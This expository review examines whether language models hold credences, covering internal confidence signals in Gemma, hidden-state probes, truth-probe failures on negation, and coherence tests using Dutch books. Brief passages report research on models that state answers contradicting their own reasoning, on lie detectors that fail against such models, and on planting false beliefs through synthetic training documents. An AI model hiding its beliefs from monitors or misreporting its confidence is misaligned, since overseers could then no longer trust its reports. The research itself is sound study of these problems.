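Kumaran and colleagues looked inside models to find where their stated confidence comes from. Their just-in-time hypothesis is that a model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when asked for it. Their cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence while answering, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it if asked.

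They also asked what the confidence is based on, using a distinction from the neuroscience of decisions. On a first-order account, confidence reflects the same signal that produced the decision. If a woman is judging which of two lights is brighter, the same evidence determines both her choice and how sure she is. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the choice using partly different information, so she can realise she has just pressed the wrong button. A language model's confidence would be first-order if it simply reflected the token probabilities that produced the answer.

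Kumaran and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. They showed Gemma a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). A line break separated the answer from the request. A token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so whatever Gemma represents at the line break can't be a response to the request. They altered the activations at the line break and at the final colon, after which Gemma writes its confidence.

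They first computed a steering direction for confidence by subtracting the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering at the colon had its strongest effect later, at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

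In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the representation of the answer with an average over other answers, which made Gemma state the lowest level of confidence. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one layer only, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, even though the rest of the network still had no access to the answer. In the noising experiment, which is roughly the reverse, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence cases. This partly disrupted Gemma's ratings.

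These results could mean that the line break carries information about the answer's content rather than about confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. When they gave a question Gemma had rated with high confidence the activations from one it had rated with low confidence, Gemma's stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the line break must carry something about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

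Finally, they blocked attention links between tokens. If Gemma computed its confidence on request, the colon would have to draw on the question and answer. Blocking the links from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking a link to an irrelevant token did. With a shortened prompt, blocking the link from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. With the full prompt, blocking the same link made no difference, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

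The experiments make the just-in-time hypothesis unlikely for Gemma. The main pattern also appeared with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping worked but noising the line break had no effect, perhaps because the written reasoning contained the same information.

It is less certain that Gemma forms this signal whenever it answers a question. In the experiments, Gemma read its answer in a prompt that began by saying it had given that answer before. Kumaran and colleagues point out that reading and writing the same tokens produce the same activations, but this holds only if the preceding text is also the same. That opening statement might have led Gemma to assess the answer before anyone asked for its confidence.

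### What the stored signal might be

Kumaran and colleagues favour a second-order account. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token from the activations at the last token before the answer, but altering those activations did not change its stated confidence.

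Gemma's stated confidence is therefore more than its token probabilities put into words. But even with the additional information, it was slightly worse than the average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). Some of the extra 38% could reflect how familiar the subject is, or a tendency to express high confidence. The six measures also leave out some first-order information. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, they don't show whether the other 0.4 goes to "It's Canberra" or to "Sydney".

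A model's stated confidence may also come from a different internal state than the one that best tracks accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, while the entropy of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations represent accuracy and stated confidence in orthogonal directions, so one can change without the other.

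We could then say that the state that tracks accuracy is the credence and that the model's reports misrepresent it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes a search for an internal mechanism that inflates stated confidence in wrong answers, and such a mechanism would fit this view. Or we could say that the reports express the model's credence, but that the model forms this credence without using better information it also contains. People can do this too, as when a gambler has seen all the evidence that a bet is bad but is still sure he will win.

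The choice of which quantity to treat as the credence affects attempts to make models' reports more honest. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method that trains models to hedge according to how often their sampled answers agree, and says this preserves the model's "underlying beliefs". But the hedges are faithful to those beliefs only if the sampling frequency is the credence. If the credence is instead the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break, the training would make reports less faithful wherever that signal and the sampling frequency disagree.

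### Does reporting a credence require introspection?

Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process they found is introspection in a strong sense. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for it. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, such as that it was guessing. The second condition is stricter than the second-order account that Kumaran and colleagues defend, which requires only a separate evaluation of the answer.

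Showing that a state causes a report doesn't satisfy this requirement. When a model classifies a film review as positive, its internal states cause the verdict, but the verdict is about the review. Similarly, the signal at Gemma's line break might represent that an answer is likely to be right without representing anything about Gemma.

Singh and colleagues found simpler explanations for the results of earlier introspection tests. In one test, models had to predict how strongly they would favour a fact they had learned over a false claim in the prompt, such as Paris over Rome as the capital of France. Llama 3 70B chose the correct category out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the model's initial representations of names such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. In another test, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it could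 detect the change. Some models could, but they often gave the same report when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with the concept.

Reporting a credence may not require this kind of introspection. Singh and colleagues mention Alex Byrne's view that people can find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. If someone asks how sure you are that Canberra is the capital of Australia, you think about Australia rather than your own mind. A model that evaluates its answer and writes "95%" as a result may be doing much the same thing, provided the evaluation is a credence.

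Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found little sign that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, but Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted whether they were correct more accurately than Llama did, apparently because Qwen had more knowledge.

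*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong. The probes predicted a model's success about 5% better from its own activations than from the other model's. A model's own activations gave no such advantage in mathematics.

Predicting success is different from reporting a credence. A doctor may be better than her patient at predicting whether the patient's guess about a diagnosis is right, but the patient is the one who can say how sure he is. The difference is clearest for confident mistakes. If a model firmly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, an honest report would state high confidence, while an accurate prediction would give its answer a low chance of being right.

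## Do hidden-state probes read confidence or only predict accuracy?

Most researchers train their probes on records of which answers were right, and a probe can predict right answers well without detecting how sure the model is of them. A probe reading of 0.85 for "Canberra" therefore may not measure the model's confidence, even though it comes from the model's hidden activations.

### What a probe learns

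A probe of the kind in the Canberra example turns the activations h into a reading p = σ(w·h + b). To fit it, a researcher grades each answer as y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, then chooses w and b to make the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

as low as possible. She usually tries several layers and keeps the one whose probe does best on new questions. The grades come from an answer key, so the model's confidence plays no part in the fitting. If a model is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the grade is 0 and the fitting pushes p down.

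*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares a probe that predicts accuracy from difficulty to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who is often right without watching the student. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about capitals and 30% of questions about prime factors. A probe that detected only the subject would assign 0.9 to every answer about capitals and 0.3 to every answer about factors. With equal numbers of each, it would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.81, but within each subject it couldn't distinguish answers the model was sure of from guesses.

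A probe may also compute the right answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a calculation even when the model wrote a wrong one. The model may have represented the correct result but failed to write it, or the probe may have learned to calculate it from the original numbers encoded in the activations. The paper concludes that its evidence doesn't fully justify the first explanation.

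### The trouble with negation

The P(IK) predictor that Kadavath and colleagues built in 2022 resembled these probes, but they trained the model itself along with the new output. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used statements instead of questions, recording a model's activations for about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained small classifiers on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The classifiers did well, which suggested that the model represented truth in a similar way across subjects.

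Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find such a representation without an answer key. Their method takes a statement and its negation, with readings p⁺ and p⁻, and fits the probe to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two readings add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, slightly better than asking the models directly.

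In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt both methods for LLaMA 30B. They first tested six probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five did worse than chance. This could happen if the probes responded to "earth", "orbit" and "sun" but not to "doesn't". Herrmann and Levinstein then added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did poorly.

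Burns and colleagues' method failed in a different way. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because a researcher can always swap the labels "true" and "false". At two of the three layers tested, the more flexible probes learned to separate affirmative sentences from negated ones. A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has a loss of zero.

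Later work has partly solved the problem with negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a direction fitted only to affirmative statements mixes truth with a feature that depends on whether the sentence is negated, and that training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on factual statements also work on multiple-choice questions and on summaries of a text. The failures in LLaMA 30B therefore don't show that models lack a representation of truth.

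Herrmann and Levinstein's conceptual argument survives these improvements: a probe could still pick up a property that merely coincides with truth, such as being widely believed. Checking for coherence doesn't rule this out, because for any property F of a statement x,

Pr(x is true and has F) + Pr(x is false or lacks F) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as "true" does.

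They also point out that the fitting penalises the probe for its probabilities but does not penalise the language model. In Burns and colleagues' method, for example, readings of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so the fitting favours extreme readings even if the model's credence is 0.6.

### Training on the model's own variability

A probe can be fitted to the model's behaviour instead of an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, recorded the activations for one answer to each question, drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and calculated their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. They then labelled each question as high or low entropy and fitted a probe to these labels. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, an accuracy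 probe is trained on the label "wrong" and a semantic entropy probe on the label "low entropy".

The activations predicted semantic entropy even at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the semantic entropy probes generally detected wrong answers better than probes trained on accuracy, but worse than semantic entropy calculated from ten samples, which takes about ten times as much computation.

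This avoids only part of the problem. A probe could still learn which topics make a model change its answers without detecting how sure the model is of any of them. The probe's target, semantic entropy, is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty because it is high when a question has several right answers. And because Kossen and colleagues reduced the entropy to two labels, high and low, a reading of 0.85 means that the entropy is probably high, not that the model is 85% unsure.

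### Controlling for difficulty

Kirin tested the teacher explanation on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that solves logic puzzles. He read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on these activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On 1,164 new puzzles, he combined the token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This combination scored 0.681, and the activations scored 0.683. Adding the activations to the combination raised its score by 0.053, to 0.734, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

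Comparing two answers to the same puzzle controls for difficulty. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and facts about the puzzle. So the probe detected something besides difficulty, but it may not have been confidence. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens did just as well (75%). In a larger set of pairs, the probe worked mainly where the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, which suggests that it was detecting rushed answers. On school maths problems, it picked the right answer in only 53% of pairs, close to chance.

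Probes don't always improve on output probabilities. On programming problems, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.677 for a probe of Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.703 for the probability the model assigned to the code it wrote.

### Reading a different model

Another test is to predict one model's success from a second model's activations. If Llama's activations predict which questions Qwen answers correctly as well as Qwen's own do, the prediction doesn't depend on anything private to Qwen. Ashuach and colleagues found that the second model's activations usually did predict as well on ordinary test sets. When they reduced the questions to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions, so familiarity with the subject explains a good part of that accuracy.

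However, their models got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% of the time in maths, so Llama's confidence could stand in for Qwen's. They therefore looked separately at questions that only one model got right. On factual questions, the advantage there was about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. When they added a larger model to the comparison, the three original models' own activations raised the AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage emerged between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers, as we might expect if each model was retrieving facts from its own memory.

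Probes of different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models and found that errors were at least as strongly correlated across the models' probes as across their written judgements (0.28 against 0.25). The probes might be responding to how plausible a claim sounds. But models that learned from similar text probably share some misconceptions, and probes that read their beliefs accurately would then share errors too.

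### Transfer across subjects

A probe that has learned only which subjects are hard should fail on new subjects. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two other datasets, using three models with two to three billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, so the probes transferred, but not well.

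The results also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat a constant guess of the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the margin was 18.9 percentage points on the dataset used to train the probes and 15.2 points on other datasets. For a Gemma model and a Qwen model, the probes did worse than the constant guess on other datasets.

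Good transfer between subjects would show that the probe is not like a teacher who judges difficulty by subject alone. The probe could still be like a teacher who recognises obscure questions in any subject, since obscure names are a sign of difficulty in both history and chemistry.

### When the model is wrong

Confidence and accuracy differ most clearly when a model is sure of a wrong answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether they were right. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. They trained a probe to predict these verdicts from the activations at the line break after the answer, before the request for a verdict. Among the wrong answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.958 for predicting which ones Gemma would accept, compared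 with 0.715 for the best prediction from Gemma's output probabilities and stated confidence.

Every answer in that comparison was wrong, so the probe can't have succeeded by predicting accuracy. It's also unlikely to have been detecting difficulty, because its direction was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted whether Gemma would know the answer (cosine 0.007).

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation between confidence and accuracy in Gemma's activations before it answered. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, probes of these activations explained 58% of the variation in confidence calculated from Gemma's output probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. But they predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Any further information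 the activations held about accuracy didn't help predict when Gemma would decline to answer (0.51). The probes predicted confidence much better than accuracy, though that doesn't settle whether either measure of confidence is a credence.

Researchers can also use training to make what a model represents as true differ from what is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that supported a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Linear probes indicated that the model often represented such claims much as it represented true ones. A probe that tracked only the facts would have distinguished the false claims from the true ones.

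Slocum and colleagues' result may instead reflect how likely or coherent the claims are. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track these properties, and 40,000 training documents make a claim more likely to appear in text. However, blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, still looked different from genuine knowledge after the same kind of training, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

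Probes are less reliable when a model hides what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose written reasoning revealed beliefs that contradicted their answers. The activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models following a prompt to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

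### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter the model's activations and see how its behavior changes. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues compared 25 answers that Gemma strongly preferred to abstaining with 25 that it only slightly preferred. All 50 were right, so the difference between the two groups' average activations can't simply be a difference between right and wrong answers. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations lowered its abstention rate from 28% to as little as 7%, and subtracting it raised the rate to as much as 66.5%.

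This is good evidence that the direction influences Gemma's choices, but the direction may represent willingness to answer rather than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering. But their measure of this shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the behaviour they want to explain.

The experiments on error detection show why such tests are necessary. The researchers used the same patching method as in the study of stated confidence and recovered about 74% of Gemma's lost ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones by restoring only the line break. Restoring some later tokens recovered none of it, although probes could predict Gemma's verdict from those tokens too. Kirin also tried to steer a model towards better answers with directions from his probes, but failed.

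Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied how models judge whether they can answer a question. They measured this judgement by comparing the output probabilities of "yes" and "no", not with a probe. They corrupted the subject of a question, restored the activations one layer at a time, and recorded when the judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models, restoring activations had the strongest effect about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work located the recall of facts about a third of the way through. The judgement therefore seems to involve more than recalling the fact.

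They then taught seven models new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. The models may have judged questions by topic without accounting for what they had just learned, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen models more often judged that they could answer when they were wrong. A probe fitted before such training could also go out of date, since its labels would describe what the old model got right.

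### Distance and degree

Even if a probe finds the right state, its reading may not measure the strength of a belief. The quantity w·h + b is proportional to the distance between the activations and the boundary where p = 0.5, and this distance may instead reflect how sure an observer can be about which side of the boundary a case belongs on. For example, Lyon is much further from the Belgian border than Lille is, so someone with only rough coordinates for the two cities could be surer that Lyon was in France, although it is no more French than Lille.

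Bayes' rule shows what a well-fitted accuracy probe estimates:

p/(1 − p) = [P(h | right)/P(h | wrong)] × [P(right)/P(wrong)]

Suppose certain activations are four times as common with right answers as with wrong ones. Given those activations, a probe should output 0.8 if half the answers in its training data are right, but 0.5 if only a fifth are. Training the probe on harder questions lowers its output without changing the model's state, so at most one of these numbers can be the model's credence.

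There is some evidence that the states themselves come in degrees. Kumaran and colleagues trained their probe only on Gemma's "yes" and "no" verdicts, but its score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma's output probabilities favoured one verdict over the other. An all-or-nothing state would not naturally produce such a close match. Stronger interventions in the steering experiment also changed the abstention rate more, but that rate is an average over many questions. It could change smoothly even if Gemma switched abruptly from abstaining to answering on each question, as long as the switch happened at different intervention strengths for different questions.

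## Do a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability?

Herrmann and Levinstein made coherence one of their criteria for a belief-like state. A model that gave 0.72 to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.40 to the claim that it isn't would be incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to 1.12 instead of 1. There are two classic arguments that credences ought to be coherent.

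### Why credences should be coherent

On de Finetti's account, someone with these credences would pay 72 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Canberra is the capital, and 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.12 to get $1 and loses 12 cents whatever the capital is. If her credences added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that credences in a finite set of propositions allow one exactly when they are incoherent. If the credences are coherent, each bet has an expected profit of zero according to those credences, and so does any combination of the bets, which means no combination can lose in every possible case.

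The Dutch book argument assumes that a bettor will accept any bet at the price she considers fair. Eriksson and Hájek's monk wouldn't accept such bets because he has no preferences, and a language model has no money to lose. Defenders can reply that the bets only reveal an existing flaw, since two tickets that together guarantee $1 can't be worth a total of $1.12.

The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument in 1998 that doesn't involve betting. It assumes only that credences should be close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. Hofweber and colleagues explain it with the Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared errors. Subtracting 0.06 from each credence in the example gives a coherent pair with a lower score whether or not Canberra is the capital.

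| Credences | Error if Canberra is the capital | Error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.40 | 0.238 | 0.878 |
| 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.231 | 0.871 |

Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible case. A graph with the credence in a claim on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other shows why. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), which represents the claim being true, to (0, 1), which represents it being false. For any point off the line, the nearest point on the line is closer to both ends, and so is more accurate whether the claim is true or false.

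Credences can be coherent and still be wrong or uninformative. Credences of 0.01 that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.99 that it isn't are coherent, and so are credences of 0.5 in every claim and its negation. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to avoid Dutch books, and half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until the training also scored calibration. A model can also look coherent because it is nearly certain of everything, since probabilities close to 0 and 1 leave little room for small inconsistencies. Dragonevskiy found this in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

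### Incoherent believers

People's probability judgements are often incoherent too. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, they judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. We don't conclude from this that they have no credences. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, and being arational, like a toaster, which has no beliefs. We can't tell from incoherent answers alone whether a model is irrational or arational.

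However, attributing credences to a system is only worthwhile if they are somewhat coherent. If we know that someone is 90% sure it will rain, we can expect her to doubt that it will stay dry and to take an umbrella. If a system gave 0.9 to rain, 0.9 to no rain and 0.2 to "rain or snow", we couldn't use one of these numbers to predict the others, and we would do better to list its answers question by question. Betz and Richardson went further in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023). They concluded that the pretrained models of the time had no beliefs, because the models were inconsistent and had trouble with negation. By that standard, many people would have no beliefs on some subjects.

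Incoherent answers can even come from coherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models about 24 pairs of possible events in 2025. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' results tended to differ from zero in the same direction as people's, though larger models were closer to zero. One theory of human judgement explains this pattern by saying that people mentally sample cases and then shift their estimates toward 1/2. Suppose someone whose underlying credence is θ imagines ten cases, then adds one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. Her average answer is (10θ + 1)/12. Even if her underlying credences are coherent, the expression will average 1/12, or about 0.08, instead of zero, because it adds two judgements and subtracts only one.

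Zhu and Griffiths think language models may work in a similar way. But they note that answering 0.5 to every question would produce deviations from zero in the same direction, so the pattern is weak evidence of underlying coherent credences.

### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's theorem to measure incoherence. They chose 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date in late 2025. They showed models the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and normally asked about each event in a separate session. Including follow-up experiments, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, mostly from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

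For each set of answers, they calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities with a total stake of 1. In one particularly incoherent set, the probability was 0.4000 for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 for a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 for either of these. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the separate events, for about 0.261 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event for about 0.272. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel out and she keeps

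(0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.0111

This profit also measures how far the three probabilities are from being coherent. At least one of them would have to change by 0.0111 or more, and raising the first two and lowering the third by 0.0111 each would be enough.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. For Mistral, making a typical set of answers coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 0.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, so a test of accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the difference in coherence. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen text from after the dates they were asked about, which could have affected their accuracy.

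Questions that linked events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks' returns on the same day, the average profit, their measure of incoherence, rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can't lower this measure, so they also compared sets of eight questions with more or fewer logical links. The sets with more links still gave higher profits, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

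Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect and could increase incoherence tenfold. Two of the most harmful were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. The gut feeling has some relevance, because a model that trusted the user would move towards 70% both when asked about an event and when asked, in another session, about its opposite. Remarks that the user had drunk coffee or that her phone battery was at 70% have no such relevance, but they also increased incoherence. This raises the further question of whether a model has a single credence at all if such remarks change its answer.

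Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

### Coherence by calculation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with 30 sets of forecasting questions. In separate conversations, the three models tested usually gave incoherent answers to more than half the sets. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B on only one set. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.72 can work out that the next should be 0.28, which shows only that it can apply the rules of probability, as a calculator can. Coherence between separate conversations is better evidence of a stable underlying state, because the model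 can't adjust one answer to fit another.

Newer models do well even on this harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven models. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is careless. It should then give the report a probability of

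0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for each probability in a separate session and compared the direct answer with the probability calculated from the parts. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

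Every question had an exact answer, so a model that calculated each answer correctly would automatically be coherent. All seven models were nearly coherent on the synthetic problems that stated every number. The other questions are more informative because some described the evidence only in words such as "usually", so a model had to choose its own numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent inconsistency on these was only about 3 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. This is some evidence that it makes stable judgements and combines them properly, though these judgements are about short invented records rather than the real world.

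### A statement and its negation

Some models now give probabilities instead of text. Jev, a "typed-decision" model from the company TypeSafe, reads a description of a case and returns a probability for a yes-or-no question or for each option in a list. TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions, but calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee coherence between different kinds. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) therefore gave 160 cases to Jev and to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. In each case, exactly one of three labels was correct. For example, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't.

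| Source of the probability | Average distance of the two answers' sum from 1 |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 |
| Qwen, probability of "yes" as the first token | 0.293 |

Jev was the most coherent on this test, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Repeating the same questions changed its answers too little to explain the excess.

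Li and colleagues calculated Qwen's first-token probabilities in nearly the same way as Hofweber and colleagues calculate credences. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation. On average, it gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", a total well below 1. Hofweber and colleagues' definition allows for this incoherence. But the probabilities Qwen stated added up to slightly more than 1 on average. The first-token and stated probabilities can't both be accurate measures of the same credences, so at least some of the incoherence must come from how the credences were measured.

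### Updating on evidence

The rules of probability also constrain how credences should change. Suppose a model gives two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 each, and says that a certain test result has a probability of 0.6 if the first is true and 0.2 if the second is. After seeing the result, it should give the first hypothesis a probability of

(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models' updates depart from this standard. Some ways of presenting the evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities are inaccurate. In the example, a model that moved only to 0.6 would be inconsistent with the probabilities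 it had stated, but it might be closer to the truth if those probabilities exaggerated the value of the test. An interpreter could then reasonably say that the model's credences are the probabilities it reaches after seeing evidence, and that it is bad at stating how strong evidence is.

Reasoning before answering makes updates much more consistent. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins and gave models the starting probabilities and the details of each experiment. The models updated poorly without reasoning, but with it Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian would. Since the prompt supplied all the numbers, this mostly shows that the model can do the calculation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which bears more directly on the models' own states, reports that early in an interaction, beliefs decoded from models' internal states followed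 Bayes' rule more closely than stated beliefs did, but that both became less consistent as the interaction went on.

### Two conflicting norms

Hofweber and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a purely pretrained model to be coherent, because its task is to match text that contradicts itself. Training for truthfulness adds a second norm, which does require coherence because the world contains no contradictions. An assistant trained in both ways is subject to both norms. If it contradicts itself, we can't tell from its answers whether it is failing to be rational or succeeding in matching its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think people don't face this conflict, since they learn from a coherent world. People also learn from one another's contradictory claims, but without trying to reproduce them.

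Researchers can separate the two norms by training models on text whose consistency they control. Betz and Richardson created 15 simulated authors who each had consistent beliefs about the order of a set of items but disagreed with one another. Small models trained on these authors' texts had incoherent credences. The models became more coherent when they trained on text they had generated themselves by starting from their strongest beliefs and spelling out the consequences. Hofweber and colleagues report that in their own later experiment, a model's probabilities were more incoherent when its training text was more incoherent.

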